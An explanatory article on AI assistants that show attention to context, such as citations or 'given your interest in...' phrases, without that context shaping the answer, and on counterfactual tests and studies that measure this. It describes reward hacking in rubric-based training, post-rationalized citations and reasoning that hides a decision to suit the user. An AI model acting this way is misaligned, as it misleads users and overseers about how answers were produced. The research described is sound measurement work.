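# When AI assistants show attention to context without using it

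## What it means to show attention to context without using it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes each reply from a context: instructions from its developer and user, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents retrieved by a search, and any facts the system has stored about the user. Replies often show attention to this material, for example by citing a document, repeating a rule from the instructions, or opening a recommendation with "given your interest in cycling". Sometimes the answer would have been the same without the material, though a reader will naturally take such signs to mean that the material shaped it.

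In an invented example, someone asks an assistant how to keep coffee beans fresh and says they want to spend no more than 30 euros. The assistant has a stored note that this person teaches at a primary school, and a search has returned a few articles about coffee. It replies: "Since you're a teacher with busy mornings, you'll want something simple. Keeping to your 30-euro limit, put the beans in an airtight container and keep it somewhere cool and dark [2]." The advice is sound, article 2 supports it, and a suitable container costs about 15 euros. But if the assistant still recommends an airtight container in a cool, dark place when asked again without the note, then without the spending limit, then without the articles, none of the three affected its advice, even though the reply refers to them all.

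### Display and use

*Display* means a visible sign in the reply that the assistant attended to an item of context. An assistant *uses* an item when changing or removing it would change the substance of the reply, meaning what the reply asserts, recommends or does. Removing article 2 would also remove the marker "[2]", but the marker is the display itself, so its loss doesn't count as a change of substance. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) applied much the same standard in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* when they asked people which facts about a user matter to a given prompt. They told annotators to call a fact irrelevant only if the response "would be unchanged without it", and a fact could count as relevant whether the response mentioned it or merely reflected it.

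An assistant can show attention to context without using it, use it without showing attention to it, do both, or do neither. In the table below, the assistant has a stored note that the user is vegetarian, and the user asks what to cook tonight.

| Combination | Reply with the note | Reply without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Shown and used | "Since you're vegetarian, try mushroom risotto." | "Try chicken risotto." |
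| Used but not shown | "Try mushroom risotto." | "Try chicken risotto." |
| Shown but not used | "Since you're vegetarian, try mushroom risotto." | "Try mushroom risotto." |
| Neither | "Try mushroom risotto." | "Try mushroom risotto." |

The user sees only the middle column, where the "shown and used" and "shown but not used" replies are identical. The two cases differ in the right-hand column, which contains the reply the assistant would have given under other circumstances. Someone has to generate that reply to tell the cases apart.

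Citations raise the same difficulty. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that happened to agree. The output is identical either way. Under the paper's definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Establishing that effect requires examining how the model produced the answer. One way to do this is to change the city named in the document. A model that relied on the document should then either change its answer or reach the old one by some other route.

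Assistants often use context without mentioning it, sometimes deliberately. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, the researchers used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell the chatbot to personalize through content, tone or suggestions instead of stating outright what it knew about the person.

It also happens when nobody has asked for discretion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions with two opposing sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's own leanings. A model grader that saw only the final answer marked whether it took the user's side. In a separate pass, a grader that saw only the reasoning written before the answer marked whether it recorded a decision to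 suit the user. The researchers counted an answer only if it took a stance on a question where the same model, given no clue, had not committed to a side. Between 43 and 58 percent of these answers followed the clue, depending on the clue's form and location. All 15 models more often followed the clue without recording a decision to suit the user when it came from a tool, meaning an outside program such as an email search, than when it was in the user's own message. The display at issue here is in the reasoning rather than the reply, and some of the agreement may be luck because there were only two sides to choose from. But the study scored the answers separately from the reasoning, so it could find a gap between them that a single overall rating would have missed.

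The reverse case, in which a response shows attention to context without using it, is the one that gives readers a false impression. Zhang and colleagues call one version of this "mechanical attribute invocation", in which the response opens with "Given your interest in machine learning..." but does not meaningfully adapt its content. Real examples can be harder to classify. One response in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) correctly explains gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then adds that, given his background, he might appreciate a comparison with crime statistics. Only the comparison draws on his career. Whether this counts as use depends on whether an analogy is part of the substance of an explanation, which graders should decide before looking at the results.

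An assistant is often right not to use an item in its context. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) contrasts a taste for Sichuan food, which is irrelevant to a weather forecast, with vegetarianism, which should always affect a food order. Showing attention to an item can still be useful when the assistant doesn't use it. The coffee drinker can open article 2 and confirm the advice, whether or not the article helped produce it. But the coffee drinker can't infer from the marker that the advice came from the article, and readers may be relying on that inference in medicine or law, where checking a source takes expertise.

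### How documents and personal facts reach the assistant

Most citations in assistants' replies come from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search program finds passages that match the user's question and places them in the context, and the language model writes an answer with markers pointing to the passages. Some systems instead write the answer first and then look for supporting passages. Wallat and colleagues class these citations as unfaithful by design, since the passages arrive too late to influence the answer. When the passages come first, the reader can't tell from the order alone whether the model used them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) observe in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that the answer can be right and the citation well formed and real even though the model never drew on the passage.

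Facts about the user reach the model in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that infers lasting facts from past conversations, selects those that seem relevant to the new prompt, and works them into the reply. When the model writes, a remembered fact is just more text in its context. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for assistants with memory, loads notes such as "prefers code over prose" and instructs the model to adapt its response to the user's preferences. An assistant that opens with "since you prefer code" may therefore be clumsily following its developer's instruction.

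### How grades shape what an assistant writes

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on grades. In *preference training*, people compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher with the reward model. The reward model can learn only from features that correlated with people's choices. Some of these are *proxies*, which graders reward because they usually accompany what the graders want, but which a model can produce without it. For example, a confident tone often accompanies a good answer but is easy to add to a bad one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes even a well-trained reward model's score as at best correlated with how well the assistant performs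 in practice. He lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the common signs that early chat models had received too much of this training.

When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers don't need a reward model. The program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward if they match. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on whether the response includes citations or courtesies. However, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many such schemes add a separate reward for format, such as placing the final answer inside a particular tag.

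Advice about health has no single right answer for a program to match, and neither does advice about coffee. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) took reinforcement learning into territory of this kind with *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria against which a language model scores each reply. A language model in that role is a *model judge*. In the version that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, set out, the judge gives each criterion *j* a mark *g* of 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

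$$R = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where *w* is the weight of the criterion. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so a reply that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault earns exactly 1.

Suppose the rubric for the coffee question has three criteria: the storage advice is right (weight 5), the advice respects the spending limit (weight 3), and the reply adapts the advice to the user (weight 2). A judge that accepts "Since you're a teacher with busy mornings" as adaptation gives 10 points out of 10, a reward of 1.0. A stricter judge withholds the 2 points for adaptation, and the reward falls to 0.8. Those 2 points are *false credit*, a mark that a stronger or better instructed judge would not have given. If the lenient judge supplies the reward during training, replies with that phrase will score higher than otherwise identical replies without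 it, and the training algorithm will make such phrases more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much of a training reward is false credit by having three stronger models regrade the same replies and counting a criterion as met only when all three agree.

The general name for this failure is *reward hacking*, the pursuit of a proxy in place of the goal. Definitions differ in a way that matters here. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

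$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias term covers a judge's preference for long replies, flattery and assurances of quality within the reply. Hacking then means that training raises the bias term instead of quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which it credits to Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which the measured reward goes up while the true objective goes down. Adding seven unnecessary words about teaching leaves the coffee advice about as good as it was. An assistant that learned to add them to collect points would be hacking its reward under the first definition, but would not meet the stricter one until the habit began to make its replies worse.

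### The three parts of the claim

One explanation for why assistants show attention to context without using it is that the display is a learned proxy for use. This explanation combines three claims: graders like signs of attention, the signs are easy to produce, and training therefore teaches assistants to produce them whether or not they use the context. The explanation is plausible, but each claim needs its own evidence, and it is easy to accept all three on evidence for only one.

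1. Display occurs without use. Evidence for this comes from changing the context and comparing the replies, as Khan and Bhuyan did when they found roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on questions drawn from Wikipedia.
2. Graders reward display when use is held fixed. It isn't enough that highly rated replies contain more citations, because replies with citations may also be better replies. The grader has to see the same substance with the sign and without it. Zhang and colleagues found that several open-weight model judges scored replies higher when they named a fact about the user, while human ratings barely moved, but the replies they compared differed in other ways too.
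3. Training on those grades increases display. Showing this takes measurements over the course of training, and preferably a second training run with a different reward. Wang and colleagues report one case in which empty claims to have met the rubric became more common as training went on, and earned high rewards.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Assistants learned to write from human text, and people who write "given your interest in cycling" have usually thought about the cycling. A model could copy the phrase without the thought, even if no grader ever rewarded it. Training could also leave the amount of display unchanged even though graders favor it, because the assistant already produced it at every opportunity or because another part of the reward discouraged it. And training could increase display for reasons unrelated to the grades, for example because developers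 had the model imitate replies that were full of it.

Some researchers call output of this sort *performative*. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the word in *Reasoning Theater* for reasoning text in which deliberation continues after the model has internally settled on an answer. They detected this with probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. On easy recall questions, the probes could often identify the answer long before it was apparent in the text. On harder science questions, the gap was smaller and the deliberation was more often genuine. The word therefore describes a particular output, since the same model can be performative on one question and not on the next. Applied to context, it means that a reply displays an item from the context without using it.

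A model can show attention to context without using it and still have no intent to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an imaginary machine that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the machine did not choose the statement for its effect on the listener. The same may be true of the model's remark about busy mornings. Evidence of something closer to intent would have to show that the model favors the misleading reply more strongly when misleading the reader benefits it.

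## How to test whether an assistant used a piece of context

To find out whether an assistant used an item of context, a tester can change the item, run the assistant again and compare the replies. Such a counterfactual test works on any assistant whose context the tester can edit, even when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. The full procedure is:

1. Name the item and the part of the reply it should affect.
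2. Choose an intervention: remove the item, swap it for another, contradict it, or add an irrelevant item.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the question, the order of the documents and the model's settings.
4. Run the assistant several times on each version of the context.
5. Score display and substance separately.
6. Subtract a control.
7. Report uncertainty by question, not by claim.

The tester should choose which outcome to measure before seeing any results. Two long replies almost always differ somewhere, so a tester who looks for a difference afterwards will find one. Khan and Bhuyan wrote down their main outcome before they ran the scoring program. For a question about dinner and a stored note that the user is vegetarian, the natural outcome to measure is which dish the assistant recommends.

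| Intervention | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the note | Something else may supply the same information |
| Swap | "Vegetarian" becomes "loves steak" | The new item may have an effect that the old one lacked |
| Contradict | Add a later note that the user eats meat | The assistant may read the new note and overrule it |
| Add an irrelevant item | Add a note that the user owns a bicycle | The item may turn out to be relevant after all |

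Deleting an item can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the tester deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" now refers to John.

### Scoring and controls

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that if a tester runs a prompt once, edits it and runs it once more, chance alone may explain the difference. They instead draw *k* replies from each version. They score how similar in meaning the replies to the original prompt are to one another, then how similar they are to the replies to the edited prompt, and measure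 the gap between the two sets of scores. To see how large a gap chance produces, they shuffle all 2*k* replies into two random groups, measure again, and repeat this *B* times. If *c* of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

A small *p* means that chance is unlikely to explain the shift in meaning. If *p* is large, the assistant may still have used the item in a way that this measure of similarity didn't detect.

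An overall similarity score between two replies reflects both how they mention the context and what they recommend. "Since you're vegetarian, try mushroom risotto" and "Since you love steak, try mushroom risotto" differ in meaning but recommend the same dish. The tester should extract the dish from each reply, compare only the dishes, and count mentions of diet separately.

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction in a system that decides which facts about a user an assistant should store. For each candidate fact, the system generates one reply with the fact and one without, keeping everything else the same. One model judge picks the better reply without knowing the fact or which reply had access to it. A second judge sees the fact and decides whether it materially changed the reply. The system therefore doesn't credit the fact when one reply was better by chance.

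The simplest control is to rerun the same prompt, but if the tester has switched off the randomness, a rerun normally returns the same reply and the control shows no change. Any edit to the context, even an irrelevant one, may still change the wording. An irrelevant edit of about the same length is therefore a stronger control, because it shows how much the reply changes when the context changes in a way that shouldn't matter. A control can overturn a result. In one version of their planted-words test, Khan and Bhuyan measured citation rates of 79 to 90 percent, against 100 percent in the control.

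### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has a note that its user is vegetarian, and a tester asks it 200 different questions about what to eat. For each question, the tester collects one reply with the note, another from the identical prompt, and a third after swapping "vegetarian" for "eats everything". The assistant mentions the diet in 180 of the first replies, or 90 percent. Its recommendation changes in 60 cases after the swap (30 percent) and in 40 cases on a mere rerun (20 percent). The effect of the diet is

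$$30\% - 20\% = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

beside a display rate of 90 percent. Someone who skipped the rerun would have credited the diet with three times as large an effect.

Swapping the diet raises the share of recommendations that change by 10 points, from 20 percent on a plain rerun to 30 percent. The share that depends on the diet could be somewhat higher, because some of those recommendations might have changed on a rerun anyway. If chance and diet act independently, and a recommendation stays the same only when neither changes it, then the share *d* that depends on the diet satisfies 0.8 × (1 − *d*) = 0.7, so *d* is 12.5 percent. Since 90 percent of the replies mention the diet and only 30 percent of the recommendations change after the swap, at least 60 percent of the replies mention the diet but keep the same recommendation.

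With 200 separate questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 2 to 18 points, if we treat the two rates as independent. If the 200 recommendations instead came from 40 questions, with five in each reply that always changed together, the tester would have only 40 independent observations. The interval would then run from about −9 to 29 points, which includes zero. Khan and Bhuyan faced this problem with answers that contained up to seven claims. They resampled whole questions with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the effect each time, and reported the range that held the middle 95 percent of the results.

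A better outcome measure can help as much as more questions. A tester who counts any new dish as a change will count a switch from lentil curry to mushroom risotto, although both are vegetarian. Recording only whether the dish contains meat should produce far fewer changes on reruns, and any changes after the swap will be directly relevant to the diet.

### When removing an item changes nothing

Suppose two articles about coffee both recommend an airtight container. If the tester removes either one, the other still supplies the advice and the reply stays the same. The test then counts neither article as used, even if removing both would change the reply. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, compare this to asking three people the way to a café. Two say to turn left, one says to turn right, and the traveler turns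 left. The researchers would credit the first person who said left and give the second almost no credit for repeating the advice. But their measure counts only what an item adds to everything else in the context. They prove that it gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, so the first person would get no credit either.

One way to detect such cases is to test an item alone as well as removing it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave models multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity with six passages each. They measured accuracy with all the passages, with none, with only the passages that a method ranked highest, and with everything except those. From these they calculated

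$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

where *A* is accuracy. On the model Qwen3-32B, the single passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57 percent of the benefit of the full context when it stood alone. Removing it cost only 7 percent of that benefit, since the other passages could largely make up for it. If the question is whether the assistant used a fact rather than a particular document, the tester should remove every copy of the fact together.

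A model's own knowledge can also substitute for a missing document, and the tester can't delete that knowledge. Trinh and colleagues trained copies of their models on the source of half the passages and then scored the passages again. Three of the four methods they tried score a passage by how much the reply's probability depends on it, and those scores shifted downward after the training. A low score can therefore mean that the passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents. When the researchers used the scores to guess which passages came from the training material, the best result was 52 percent, against 50 percent for chance. This test is somewhat unfair to the methods, because the labels record only where a passage came from, and a model may still use a passage it has seen before. But it shows that testers can't use the scores to tell which passages a model already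 knows.

A simple precaution is to ask the question without any documents first. If the model gives the same answer as it does with the document, removing the document can't show whether the model used it. The tester then needs a question whose answer the model couldn't already know, such as the opening hours of an invented museum. Swapping one plausible set of hours for another in the document tests whether the model's answer depends on it.

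A test that contradicts a fact in the model's memory is harder to interpret, because the result also depends on whether the model favors the document over its memory. If a document names another German capital and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have ignored the document, or it may have processed the claim and rejected it. If the model switches to the document's answer, that shows it will follow the document when document and memory disagree, but not where its answer came from when they agreed. Wallat and colleagues treat such conflicts between memory and context as a separate field of research from citation faithfulness.

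Sometimes an assistant considers a piece of context and correctly concludes that it doesn't change the answer. If a user has a 30-euro limit and the assistant recommends a 15-euro container, the limit has no effect on the advice, but "keeping to your 30-euro limit" may still be an honest report of a check. If the tester lowers the limit to 10 euros and the assistant suggests reusing a jar instead, the assistant responds to the limit when it matters, though this doesn't prove that it checked the limit in its first reply.

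ConMem applies a similar idea to stored facts, using one question where the fact should matter, one where it shouldn't, and one where a change in circumstances would make it a mistake to apply the fact. In the motivating example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant stores that the user is vegetarian. Weeks later, it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. A plain counterfactual test would show that the assistant used the note, but not that using it was a mistake. The system's decisions about what to store matched users' own in 75 percent of 1,079 cases, a modest success given that storing everything would have matched in 72 percent. Its advantage was larger on a measure that gives equal weight to the facts users wanted stored and those they didn't, where it scored 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for storing everything.

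### Removing many subsets of the context

Redundancy hides an item's effect when the tester removes one item at a time. ContextCite removes random subsets instead. It divides the context into sentences and keeps or drops each with probability one half. For each subset, it calculates how probable the model's original reply would have been. It then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

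Here *P* is the probability of the original reply, *v* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, and the weight *w* is the sentence's score. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, and few subsets are needed. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

The two coffee articles show the benefit of using random subsets. Suppose the original advice has a probability of 0.95 if at least one article is present and 0.05 if neither is. On the log-odds scale used in the equation, these are about 2.9 and −2.9, a gap of 5.9. Removing one article while the other remains has no effect. In random subsets, the other article is missing half the time, and removing the first then lowers the log-odds by the full 5.9. Its average effect is about 2.9, so each article is credited with half the gap (ignoring the push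 toward zero). With five copies, an article matters only when the other four are all missing, so its average effect falls to a sixteenth of the gap, or about 0.4. On average, only one subset in 32 would leave out all five.

The linear model also wrongly predicts that removing one of the two articles will make the reply less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest keeping a few subsets out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their effects. Shapley values divide credit more evenly, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to retrieved documents. They average a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added, so five identical articles would each get a fifth of the credit. But ten documents have 1,024 possible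 subsets, so exact calculation is feasible only for small collections.

In tests on summarization and two kinds of question answering, ContextCite with 32 subsets of the context matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing single sentences. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the reply.

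ContextCite can also miss indirect use. If a reply states that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, and ContextCite may find no source for it. Similarly, once a reply has begun "Since you're vegetarian", those words alone make a meatless dish likely, so removing the stored note may barely change the probability of "mushroom risotto". The tester should therefore remove the note and let the assistant write a whole new reply. *Tokengeist* (2026) finds indirect use by tracing a statement to the earlier steps that influenced it, then tracing those steps in turn. In conversations where a model used tools, this raised the share of true sources that ContextCite found from 42 to 86 percent on one model.

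The most recent work tries to reduce the number of model calls. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that they could estimate the effect of removing each item with a number of calls that doesn't grow with the length of the context. The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as items fade out. They tested the method on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Because it estimates the effect of removing one item at a time, it would still give duplicates no credit.

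### Attention scores and internal states

As a model writes, it computes attention weights, which set how much information it draws from each earlier word. A high weight on the vegetarian note is weak evidence that the note affected the choice of dish, because the model also has to draw on the note to write "since you're vegetarian".

In the ContextCite experiments, average attention was nearly as good as subset removal at finding influential sentences on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of open models on yes-or-no reading questions. Average attention in one model typically accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the other's attention, but only about half a percent of the variation in how the other responded when sentences were removed. Because this compares different models, it may understate how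 well attention predicts the effects of removal within a single model. It still shows that similar attention in two models is not evidence that they use the same context.

Attention is more useful when removal experiments show which parts of it to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a separate weight to each attention head, one of the many units in a model that compute attention. They learned the weights from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. On new examples, the weighted attention performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals every time, with a small fraction of the computation. Because the scores predict the effect of removal, prior knowledge causes the same problems for them as it does for removal experiments.

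Probing a model's internal activity can show that the model has registered the user's diet, but showing that the diet affected the dish requires altering that activity. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, at least for short questions in one fairly small model. The method identifies components that matter but not the paths between them.

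Inputs and outputs can reveal whether a citation is faithful when the tester can change the document and watch the answer follow. Van Dort and Heuss argue that inputs and outputs alone can't reveal this, and they are right about a single reply and about cases where the document and the model's memory agree. Internal methods haven't yet solved these harder cases either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal states with and without a document to detect whether the document was in its training data, but the researchers say that this doesn't establish which source an individual reply used.

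These methods don't work on many commercial assistants. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models don't even give users the probabilities of output words, which ContextCite also needs. An open model is a poor substitute. Between open and closed models, one model's answers typically accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences in one accounted for only 40 percent of the variation in those effects in the other. The tester has to rerun the closed assistant itself to learn whether it used an item.

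## Checking whether cited sources shaped the answer

A citation links a statement to a document, so a tester knows which part of the context to change. Most evaluations skip this test and check only whether the document supports the statement, which is called *citation correctness*. *Citation faithfulness*, as Wallat and colleagues define it, also requires that the document helped cause the statement.

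In their Berlin example, a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree, so the citation is correct but unfaithful. This is called *post-rationalization*. It can also produce incorrect citations, such as when the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

Checking whether the cited document supports the statement would catch the nightlife citation, but it can't distinguish a correct post-rationalized citation from a faithful one. Such checks usually use an entailment model, a program that tests whether one text implies another. Its inputs are the statement and the cited document, which are the same whether the assistant read the answer in the document or remembered it, so the result must also be the same, however accurate the model is. Post-rationalized citations may even score well, since the assistant picked the document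 because it agreed with the answer.

### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed for retrieval-augmented generation. They used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They had the model answer from five documents, took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added that phrase to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document.

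The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when it was a random document, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the answer had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

This was the first measurement of post-rationalization in citations. The 57 percent figure is how often one model, in one condition, cited documents containing a planted phrase. It doesn't mean that 57 percent of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment also lacked a control to show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the phrase.

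Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with that control and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, which makes it clear what each citation is for. Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words with the most letters from one sentence of the answer and appends them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
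3. The model answers again, and the program finds the sentence closest to the original and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

The passage the model first cited stays in the context throughout. In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from an article about him. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman cartoon and didn't mention Ledger or the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

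Some altered passages might have received a citation anyway, so the researchers subtract the rate without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the main version of the test, the program plants the words in a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. The attributable rate was 14.0 percent on Natural Questions, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI (questions with many answers), 14.8 percent on HAGRID (information-seeking questions) and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and the last on other web text. The researchers' summary figure of one citation in seven fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven.

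These rates are far below 57 percent, but the two studies differed in model, prompt, planted phrases and scoring, so it's hard to say why. One difference in scoring is that Khan and Bhuyan kept answers in which the planted words didn't reappear. Even when they had planted nothing, the same words came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers because the model had written them before. The return of a phrase therefore doesn't show that planting it had an effect.

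### How the control changes the result

The control made the greatest difference when the program planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, they got rates of 79 to 90 percent. These rates do not by themselves show widespread post-rationalization, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them. The attributable rate was therefore −15.9 points, and across the four datasets it ranged from −10.4 to −21.1.

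The control is 100 percent by design, so any disturbance to the answer can only lower the rate. A negative rate here therefore doesn't mean that planted words deterred the model. Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gave positive rates of 10.6 to 19.7 points, but three of the four datasets had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

In the main version of the test, the control is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and because the researchers switched off randomness, the model returns its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The control therefore doesn't show whether four unrelated words would also have moved the citation. The uncited passage may also have supported the answer all along. This seems most likely on Natural Questions, where all five passages came from a single document for 37 percent of the questions.

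Another version of the test reduces both problems by replacing an uncited passage with one from a different question. Without planted words, the models cited this passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2 percent. With planted words, the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were 10.8, 4.4, 7.6 and 2.1 percent, in the same order as before. These are safer estimates of how often matching words alone can lead to a citation.

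### Agents trained to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers trained them from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps in its search. It did not reward any of the agents for citing the passage it used.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
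|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The table gives the attributable rate in the main version of the test. The only statistically significant difference from the base model was R-Search's increase of 3 points on RAGTruth, and it was not significant under either of two alternative measures. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But 7 points is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions, where the 95 percent confidence interval for Search-R1's change ran from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The training could therefore have nearly halved the rate or raised it by almost a third.

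The comparison is also limited because the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, while the test gave them five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30 percent for the base model, so the rates being compared come from somewhat different sets of questions. The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by other means.

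Still, the result is consistent with the reward. An agent that answers correctly gets full marks even if it cites the wrong passage, so training doesn't penalize the wrong citation. The base model already had this habit, so rewarding correct answers didn't create it, but the base model's earlier training could have.

Training a model to imitate replies with citations may have a larger effect on its citations. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, trained six small models on English and Hindi conversations whose replies cited numbered passages. He then deleted the passages the models had cited and measured what share of the citations disappeared. For Flan-T5-Base, this share rose from 65 percent before the training to 89 percent after it. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 77 percent to zero, so the model wrote the same citations whether or not the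 passages were there. Gemma-2-2B also fell to zero, but it had largely stopped citing on the 100 test examples, so its score means little. Similar training made citations depend more on the source in one model and less in another. The test is small and shows only whether the citations depend on the passages, so the rest of Mistral-7B's replies may still have drawn on them.

### Does a moved citation mean that the answer came from memory?

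When the citation for Heath Ledger moved to the cartoon, the article about Ledger was still in the context. The model could have taken its answer from that article both times and chosen the citation by matching words. The planted-words test therefore shows that the choice of citation can be shallow, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

A model that moves its citation to the altered passage might be following the prompt's instruction to answer using only the passages, since that passage now contains the words the program planted. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility, but they hadn't checked a sample by hand to see how often it was plausible. In the Ledger case, the cartoon passage was already about the Joker, so a lenient reader might take "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end as a garbled statement of the answer.

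To find out where an answer came from, a tester has to change the answer in the documents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. One model still said the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, citing passages where the date was now 1866. The same model followed other altered passages and said the first iPhone came out in 1967.

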